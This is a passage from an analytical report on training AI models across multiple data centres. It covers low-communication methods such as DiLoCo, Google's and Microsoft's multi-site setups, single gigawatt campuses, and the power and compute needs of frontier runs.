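*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also used the method between real sites, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. That speedup is plausible, because sending the full 192 gigabits after every step would take at least 38 seconds, so a step with two seconds of computing would take at least 40. The comparison is with conventional training over the same slow links, so it does not mean that four sites train faster than one site with the same number of chips.

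The team compared the method with conventional training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and models trained either way did about equally well on text and image tasks. The same was true of mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion parameters per token. An earlier study, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), found that DiLoCo's results improve predictably as models grow.

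DiLoCo has not always matched conventional training. According to the Google team, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) got worse models from its version of the method. The team takes this as a sign that DiLoCo has to match conventional training during pre-training, because later training will not close the gap. Google's own 5-billion-parameter models gave mixed results after further training. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 18.6 on a test of general knowledge, against 21.4 for the conventional one, but 35.4 against 23.8 on mathematics. Differences that large in both directions make it hard to rule out a small loss of quality.

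All of these models are small. Training 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and Grok 4 took roughly 17,000 times as much. The team reports that its method compares better with conventional training as models get larger. That is encouraging, but a developer would have to trust that the trend holds over four orders of magnitude more compute. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter test is much closer to the frontier in model size, and its synchronous method avoids the question of whether quality suffers because it computes the same gradient as training at a single site. A developer that can afford the fiber therefore has a good reason to use synchronous training for a frontier run. Low-communication training is most useful where links are too slow or failures too frequent for synchronous training.

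## What companies have built, and whether they need to link sites

Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centers since the first version. *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra, the company's largest model at the time, in "multiple datacenters" on Google's own chips, called TPUs. Google wires these chips together in groups called pods, which then held 4,096 chips each. The chips within a pod divided the model among themselves, and the pods used data parallelism with each other. Google found its network fast enough to keep the pods synchronous.

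*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the team trained the model the same way on newer pods of 8,960 chips. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each time, the system dropped the affected chips and continued with the rest at about 97% of full speed, after a delay of tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, by the Google engineers Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), reports a goodput of 93% for this run, against 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were replays or rollbacks while engineers debugged the model, so the share of time spent on useful steps was closer to 89% (0.934 × 0.955). These figures don't measure how much the links between data centers slowed training, because Jouppi and colleagues measure goodput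 against the system's normal speed, which already includes any waiting for the network.

In its account of the Gemini 2.5 run, Google doesn't say where the data centers were or why it used more than one. Epoch AI suspects they were two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. If so, the run took place at one site, meaning one location with its own power supply. Patel and colleagues describe Google software called MegaScaler that can also split a run across campuses in the same region.

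Epoch AI estimates that the run drew 20 to 200 MW, with a central value of 40 MW. It assumed that the run used 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, on chips that can each perform 918 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues list this chip at only 459 trillion operations per second, at both 8 and 16 bits. At that speed, the run would have needed twice as many chips and drawn 40 to 400 MW.

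A single Google campus could have supplied the power for most of that range. The western part of the Council Bluffs campus had close to 300 MW, according to Patel and colleagues, although Google used much of it for other services. Google probably spread the run across data centers to combine their chips. A pod draws only about 10 MW by Epoch AI's figures, and a run that needs more than one pod has to use data parallelism between them anyway, so it makes little difference whether the next free pod is in the same building or a few miles away. Gemini is therefore weak evidence that Google needed several data centers to get enough power, though it strongly supports the claim that synchronous training across them works for a frontier model.

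That would change if Google combined whole campuses. Google was assembling a gigawatt in Iowa and Nebraska, and Patel and colleagues expected three Google campuses around Columbus, Ohio, to reach another gigawatt by the end of 2025. They thought Google could link the two regions, which are about 1,100 km apart, to train one model with several gigawatts. NVIDIA tested synchronous training over roughly the same distance. In June 2026, Jouppi and colleagues still used Gemini 2.5 as their example of training in several data centers, although Google had released newer models. Meta's Prometheus cluster, also near Columbus, is another attempt to reach a gigawatt by pooling several buildings in one area.

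### Microsoft's linked campuses

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected a new campus near Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away, and called the result an "AI superfactory". Both are part of its Fairwater family of data centers, and it plans to link more of them. Microsoft explains in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that the availability of land and power made it attractive, and "at this point necessary", to spread the work across distant places.

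The campuses share a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fiber, some of it new and some bought years ago. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* gives this figure in "fiber miles", a unit that normally counts every strand in a cable separately. If all 120,000 miles ran between Wisconsin and Atlanta, the cable would have about 86 pairs of fibers. With the equipment in Epoch AI's design, it could carry 4.4 petabits per second, somewhat less than the design's 6 petabits. But the network extends across the country, so the link between these two campuses presumably has much less capacity.

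Microsoft's executives describe the link in two ways. Alistair Speirs, a general manager, said the network supports "one complex job" instead of the many separate applications in an ordinary data center, and Mark Russinovich, a technology chief, described what amounts to synchronous data parallelism. But Scott Guthrie, who heads the cloud business, writes in *Infinite scale* that the network allows "dynamic allocation of diverse AI workloads", meaning that Microsoft can send each job to whichever site has free chips. Microsoft lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data among these jobs. Atlanta could therefore generate data for a model that Wisconsin is pre-training, and both sites would be working on "one complex job" in Speirs's sense.

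Neither announcement names a model that Microsoft or OpenAI pre-trained at both sites at once. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, which relies mainly on satellite images and company disclosures, puts the Atlanta site's power for computing equipment at 321 MW in October 2025 and 636 MW by June 2026, when its third and fourth buildings began operating. OpenAI and Microsoft are the likely users, but the data don't show what runs on the link between the sites.

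At that size, Atlanta would rarely need Wisconsin's help with a single run. Epoch AI estimates that its chips can perform 1.52 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. If 30% of that goes into training, as in Epoch AI's 10 GW design, then in 100 days the site could perform

1.52 × 10²¹ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about eight times the size of Grok 4. Russinovich said that others had not yet had to train across regions because they had not reached Microsoft's scale. But the site is so large that Microsoft probably did not need to link regions for pre-training in 2025, unless other work was occupying most of the chips. The need is more plausible for later models, since Microsoft says it designed the network for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters.

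### The alternative of one very large campus

Several companies have chosen to put as much power as they can in one place. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, xAI planned to expand its Colossus data center in Memphis from 350 MW to 1.5 GW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to grow from 240 MW to 1.2 GW. The developer Crusoe and the energy company Tallgrass were building a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming designed to reach 10 GW, as much power as all 23 sites in Epoch AI's design combined.

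A single campus is simpler to run. Epoch AI notes that long links add places where a run can fail, and that engineers have to schedule work, save copies of the model and keep chips synchronized across all the sites. The developer also has to deal with several sets of permits and regulators, find skilled workers and materials at each site, and get permission to lay fiber across state lines. The fiber may cost little compared with the data centers, but a delayed permit could leave billions of dollars of chips without the link they need for the run.

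A developer with one campus is also freer to change its training methods, because any method that works between distant sites also works on a single campus. Tensor parallelism, for example, exchanges data at every layer of the model, so latency rules it out between distant sites. If researchers found a better way to train that had the same requirement, only developers training on a single campus could use it. Epoch AI thinks current trends favor distributed training, but warns that a new advance could reverse them.

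The main obstacle to a large campus is the grid connection, and companies have partly avoided it by generating their own power. The first stages of Colossus and of Meta's Orion ran on hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power. By 2025 Colossus was drawing from the grid when demand was low and using its own generators at peak times. Norris and colleagues estimated that the grid has 76 GW of spare capacity for new data centers that cut their demand when power is short. A campus with its own generators can do this and keep its chips running. It can therefore use some of the same spare capacity that Epoch AI's design reaches with 23 sites, up to the limit of the campus's transmission lines.

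Generating power off-grid is harder at the scale of several gigawatts. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that it knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation, and that larger amounts would need something like a major gas pipeline. It also said that companies generally treated their own generators as a stopgap. NextEra's purchase of land in Texas for more than 5 GW suggests that plans for power projects have grown since then.

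In Atlanta, Microsoft instead picked a place where the grid is reliable enough to do without on-site generation for the chips, which saved money and construction time. Microsoft says the site can have power 99.99% of the time, so outages would add up to less than an hour a year. But if the utility asked for a cut in demand for an afternoon, such a site would have to slow its chips down or move work elsewhere, while a site like Colossus could start its generators.

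Epoch AI expects companies to secure as much power as possible at each site and to link distant sites for training only when they have no other option. It predicts that they will use single sites for clusters of up to about 1 GW, and networks of sites with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each for clusters of more than 10 GW. The forecast is vague about clusters between 1 and 10 GW, the range where the largest training runs would fall by 2028 if they kept growing at the past rate. Campuses have grown fast enough since the forecast that they will probably cover more of that range than Epoch AI expected.

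### How much power a leading model needs

Some of the best models need far less power than these plans suggest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new benchmark records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That total includes reinforcement learning and the other stages after pre-training, according to backslashN's LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) charts how well the company's models predict text after pre-training.

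Epoch AI's design gets 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP from 10 GW in 100 days. At the same ratio, 10²⁶ FLOP would take

10 GW × 10²⁶ / (5 × 10²⁸) = 0.02 GW = 20 MW

The ratio seems sound, since it gives 100 MW for Grok 4, in line with EPRI's estimate of 100 to 150 MW for the largest runs of 2025. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, chips of this kind work about half as fast, so the run would need 40 MW. Finishing in 10 days instead of 100 would take ten times as much power, or 200 to 400 MW. Fairwater Atlanta has enough power for any of these runs, and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 8 bits in about two and a half days.

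Kaplan's figure covers most of Anthropic's models, but perhaps not the largest. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on backslashN's post, guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16 bits. That would require 600 MW for 100 days, which one site could still supply. If the guess is right and the model after that takes five times as much compute, it would need 3 GW on today's chips, making it more attractive to link sites.

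Anthropic may also be unusual. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that OpenAI's pre-training results have improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Larger runs and better algorithms could both have contributed.

Pre-training has also become a less complete measure of progress. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pre-training than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, with 137 to o3's 149. The tests used different settings, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Radar Digital attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, which is much easier to spread across sites.

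### Why companies still want gigawatts

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the prices in Epoch AI's design, the buildings and chips for a 20 MW run would cost about $480 million to buy, or 5% of that quarter's spending. Since Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning for the finished models, most of the spending must go to other things, mainly experiments and serving users.

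Experiments take more computing as research speeds up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

Here labor includes work done by AI. If AI doubles the labor but computing stays the same, progress speeds up by about 46% (a factor of 2^0.55). To double the speed of progress, the company would have to double its computing as well. The exponents are assumptions, but they reflect researchers' need for more chips when they have more ideas to test. Many of these experiments fit within one site, and different sites can run different experiments without exchanging anything during training.

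Serving users is just as easy to divide, because a group of chips at one site can answer a question on its own. The site's location matters little to the user. Epoch AI estimates that spreading data centers across a region like the one in its design would save at most about 25 milliseconds per answer, while users often wait seconds for the first word.

Reinforcement learning needs only a little communication between sites. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, a grader scores the result, and training makes successful behavior more likely. Most of the chips can work on the attempts, and the sites that produce them only have to receive an updated model occasionally and send back text. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each is 16 terabits, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link of 1 terabit per second. Ten thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each, at 32 bits per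 token, total 32 gigabits and take 0.03 seconds to send back.

The drawback is that some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which can make them less useful for training. Epoch AI cites a report by the company Prime Intellect on its INTELLECT-2 model for a discussion of decentralized reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data is similar, since each site can generate its share of the text and send it on when finished.

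So a company can have good reason to build gigawatts of capacity at many sites and connect them, even if it never pre-trains a model across them. This would also explain why Microsoft built its network when the Atlanta site had only 321 MW, long before a single training run became too large for one campus. The link lets Microsoft keep expensive chips busy, and Microsoft can also use it if a later run needs more than one campus.

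### What more sites cannot supply

Ten 1 GW sites use at least as much electricity as one 10 GW site. Splitting a cluster lets a developer use power plants and transmission lines in different places, but if a region has too little generating capacity, sites there will compete for the same power. Campuses 15 to 50 miles apart, like Google's in Iowa and Nebraska, can avoid a bottleneck on a local transmission line but may still depend on the same regional supply.

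Splitting a cluster across sites also doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW cluster spread over 23 sites would use about 3.7 million chips, with roughly as much computing power as all the AI chips in the world when the design was published in 2025. A company that cannot buy that many chips has no use for 10 GW, even at a single site.

Each additional site also needs the consent of another community. Residents may object to noise, pollution from gas turbines or higher electricity bills, and a smaller data center can raise the same objections as a large one. A developer with 23 sites needs 23 local approvals, plus permission for the cables between them. But if one community refuses, the developer loses a few hundred megawatts instead of the whole project, and it can look for a replacement site anywhere the network can reach.
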